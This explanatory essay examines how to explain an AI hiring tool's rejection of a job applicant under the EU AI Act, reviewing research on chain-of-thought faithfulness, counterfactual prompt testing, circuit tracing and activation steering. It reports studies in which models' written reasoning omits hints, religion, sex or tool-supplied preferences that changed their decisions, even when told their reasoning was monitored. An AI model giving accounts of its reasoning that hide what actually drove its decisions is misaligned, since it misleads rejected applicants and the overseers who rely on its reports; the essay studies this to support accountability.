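Suppose an employer uses a tool that screens job applications, a high-risk use under Annex III of the AI Act. A software vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model. The prompt contains instructions, the job advertisement and a CV. The tool writes a short assessment and recommends an interview or a rejection. It recommends rejecting an accountant because of "limited experience with audit software", and the recruiter agrees. Her CV lists a two-year break to care for a parent, which the assessment does not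 mention.

### Why methods for tables fit badly

An engineer could treat each word of the CV as a feature that is either present or absent, but a 400-word CV has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of words, too many to compute exact Shapley values. There is also no obvious reference input, because CVs can't be averaged the way incomes can. Word order matters too, since "she trained the auditors" and "the auditors trained her" contain nearly the same words but mean different things.

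The output is just as hard to work with. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) that it is a whole text instead of a single number, and that the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs. If the tool rejects the accountant in eight runs out of ten, running it again might get her an interview, so a change to her CV that seems to reverse the decision may have had no effect.

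A screening tool may also work in several steps. It might extract the text of the CV, look up the applicant's professional profile, summarise both and compare the summary with the advertisement. If the summary omits her audit certificate, an explanation of the last step could accurately give the missing certificate as the reason for the rejection. A log of every step would reveal the mistake without any explanation method. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12), but it doesn't clearly require a log this detailed. Deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

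### Reasons the model writes itself

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Neither text is a post-hoc explanation in the usual sense, because no separate method produces it. The chain of thought can affect the answer, since the model computes each token from the earlier ones, but a justification written afterwards cannot.

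Language models learn to write explanations from text by people, so their explanations may have little to do with how they compute their answers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what Anthropic's researchers found inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

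Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model changes its answer to match. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 models with freely downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

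In the 10,276 cases where a written hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged the professor in 53.9 per cent of cases and the earlier conversation in 35.5 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A different procedure for judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent. A vendor's claim of "90 per cent faithful reasoning" therefore means very little unless the vendor also describes the hints and how the cases were judged.

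The content of the final answer matters more to the accountant, because the employer is likely to copy its letter from there. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Both mentioned it in only 32.4 per cent. An employer that wants to use the model's reasons should at least keep the reasoning as well as the answer, but some model companies give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

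### Omitted influences in hiring

Researchers have found similar omissions in recruitment decisions, not only in answers to multiple-choice questions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models the same CVs with names that suggested different races and sexes. Once they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. They examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning on 63 CVs where changing the name or similar signals reversed the decision, and none of it mentioned race or sex.

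Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on difficult problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Screening CVs is different because almost any decision about a candidate has a plausible justification. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models often chose between two equally qualified candidates when they should have declined to choose. If a model's explanation for such a choice is that one candidate is better qualified, the explanation must be wrong.

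*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its explanations. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes factors that might matter, such as sex or a formal writing style. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers count how often the decision changes in each direction. They report a factor if the difference between the two counts is statistically significant and the model making the decisions cites the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the changed decisions.

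Researchers tested seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, every model was influenced by at least one factor that its reasoning did not cite, with typical effects of 3 to 5 percentage points. In one loan example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning did not cite religion, but it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other.

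Some of these effects may come from flaws in the altered applications, although the researchers discarded 42 per cent of the proposed factors to reduce this risk. Effects of this size probably leave most decisions unchanged, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether they changed hers.

Tools that look things up may be worse. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt the answer to them. They calculated

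unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those record the decision, then 30 per cent of all answers follow the preference without recording it (0.5 × 0.6). All 15 models recorded the decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the information came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. A screening tool that can search a hiring manager's messages might pick up a preference for young candidates this way. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often.

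Written reasoning may be even less useful with newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Training could counter omissions in written reasoning, and researchers have also tried changing a model's internal state as it runs. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with three small models. The models then used hints about as often as before but concealed them less.

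### Whether written reasons satisfy the law

On this evidence, an employer cannot assume that a model's written reasons describe the procedure "actually applied" to an applicant. The tool may have rejected the accountant for the reason it gave about audit software, or because of the career break. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests that an employer cannot tell which from how fluently the explanation is written.

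The employer has a better argument under Article 86, which requires it to explain the main elements of the decision. If the recruiter read the assessment and rejected the accountant for lack of experience with audit software, that was the recruiter's reason, regardless of what caused the tool to write the assessment. But if the career break caused the tool to recommend rejection, and the recruiter would otherwise have interviewed her, a letter that doesn't mention the break arguably omits a main element. The employer's argument gets weaker the less the recruiter checks the assessment.

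Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 versions of CVs written for Singapore and found that prompting for explanations may amplify bias. A vendor that adds "explain your decision" to its prompt to comply with the Act should therefore repeat its discrimination tests.

### Changing the prompt

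A vendor can avoid relying on the model's own account by changing the prompt and observing what happens. Goethals and colleagues adapted counterfactual explanations to text in this way. Their method runs the original prompt S several times and calculates a score f(S), such as the share of outputs with some unwanted property. It then hides parts of the prompt behind underscores. A set of parts E explains the output if

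f(S) > t and f(S without E) < t

where t is a chosen threshold and no smaller part of E would be enough. The method tries single words or sentences first, then combinations. Usually a second model has to judge whether each output has the property, but a screening tool already gives a yes or a no, so the vendor can simply count rejections.

Suppose the tool rejects the accountant in eight runs out of ten, but in only two out of ten when the line about her career break is hidden, and that hiding the line about audit software makes no difference. The explanation would then be that the tool would probably have recommended an interview if her CV had not mentioned the break. That explanation would contradict the tool's own assessment. An investigator with access to the tool could repeat the test.

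Goethals and colleagues tried the method on two fairly small models. In one test, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged the political leaning of each story. The method identified words that tended to make the stories lean right. On 100 new headlines containing many of these words, 49.8 per cent of the stories leaned right, and replacing the words with synonyms cut this to 31.4 per cent. The explanations therefore reflected a general pattern in the model's behaviour. In a test on negative stories, the benefit was much smaller. Rephrasing the sentences that the method identified lowered the average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but rephrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31.

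Some of the explanations would look strange in a letter. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, one model wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs. Hiding "Trump" reduced this to none, but hiding the word "to" reduced it to one. The second result may well be true of the model, but nobody would accept "to" as a reason. CV screening has the same problem. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that models' rankings of candidates also shifted after small edits unrelated to demographics.

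Chance can also produce false explanations. Suppose no single word in the accountant's 400-word CV matters and the tool always has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting her. If the vendor hides each word in turn, runs the tool ten times and counts the word as an explanation when there are fewer than five rejections, it should expect two or three false explanations. With 100 runs per word these would practically disappear, but the vendor would need 40,000 runs just to test single words. Testing whole lines of the CV takes far fewer runs and gives explanations that people can understand.

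This method seems the best available for finding the main elements of a decision, and it resembles the information that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It is weaker as an account of the procedure applied, because it describes what the tool tends to do with her CV, while her rejection came from a single run. If the tool would have interviewed her in four runs out of ten, her rejection was partly due to chance, which an employer would be reluctant to put in writing. The method also finds nothing when a model behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains.

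To document how a model behaves in general, a provider can vary the characteristics in many applications and estimate how much each one counts on average. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) borrowed this approach from experiments on human recruiters. The model it studied gave little weight to sex or ethnicity on average, but it scored other characteristics differently depending on the applicant's sex or ethnicity. A provider that reported only the averages under Annex IV could miss these differences.

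### Tracing the computation inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network computes by examining its activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing a prompt. In circuit tracing, they replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation whose units tend to stand for recognisable concepts. They then draw a graph of how these units influence one another and the output. The strength of a connection is

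A = a · w

where a is how active the first unit is and w is its effective influence on the second.

Anthropic used this method to study how Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed the concept of Texas leading to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. This experiment is much stronger evidence than a written explanation because it shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

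But Anthropic acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might come from the approximation. Understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, while a CV and a job advertisement can run to a thousand words. Software has since automated some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) traces a circuit, groups its parts and describes them in words, though it keeps only the neurons whose influence exceeds a threshold.

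Several researchers became more optimistic about understanding individual neurons in late 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. Readable neurons would remove one obstacle to explaining decisions, but Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. A decision about a whole CV presumably involves far more neurons, and someone would still have to summarise their roles in a few sentences.

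Another approach translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation. However, the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so an investigator would need to confirm them in another way. Even an accurate description that mentions the accountant's sex would not show that the accountant's sex affected the recommendation.

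Changing the activations can show this. Karvonen and Marks found a direction u in a model's activations that separates, for example, male from female candidates. They then moved every activation v to the neutral midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

Editing the four models in this way cut differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An investigator could apply the same edit while the tool processes the accountant's CV and see whether it still recommends rejection.

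Tracing comes closest in principle to showing the procedure actually applied, because it examines the computation itself. By late 2026 it could explain selected steps and test particular suspicions, but it could not fully explain why a model rejected a candidate. Even Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to describe whole networks and, according to Lindsey, now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. For legal purposes, these methods are better suited to helping an expert check the employer's letter than to writing it.

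### What the model company, the vendor and the employer owe

The vendor is the provider of the screening tool and has the duties in Articles 11, 13 and 14. The employer is the deployer and owes the accountant an explanation under Article 86. The company that supplies the general-purpose model has no direct duty to her, although it may be the only one of the three that can examine the network.

Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied to new models since August 2025, requires the model company to give vendors documentation. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and size, the format of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. None of these explains why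 the model produced a particular output.

The vendor may get more from the written agreement that Article 25 requires with suppliers of components. The article exempts free and open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models", which implies that it covers general-purpose models. The vendor could reasonably ask for the full written reasoning and permission to run thousands of test prompts. Demanding access to activations would be harder, since Articles 13 and 14 do not clearly require explanations based on them. For tools like this one, the duty starts only in December 2027.

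Developers of models with openly available weights are exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53 if the licence is free and open-source and the model does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Even without this documentation, the vendor can run such a model on its own computers, record its activations and use published software, such as the tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It would need people who can do this, and one of the experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that few companies have the technical expertise to use advanced explanation methods.

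An employer that pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot instead of using a vendor's hiring tool may become both provider and deployer. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The chatbot company must then cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. If it has, the employer would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the company's help.

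Model companies also replace their models often, and an applicant may ask for an explanation months after the decision. If the version that assessed her CV is no longer available, nobody can rerun her case with the career break hidden. The vendor should secure continued access to each version in its contract, or run the tests at the time of the decision and store the results with the log.
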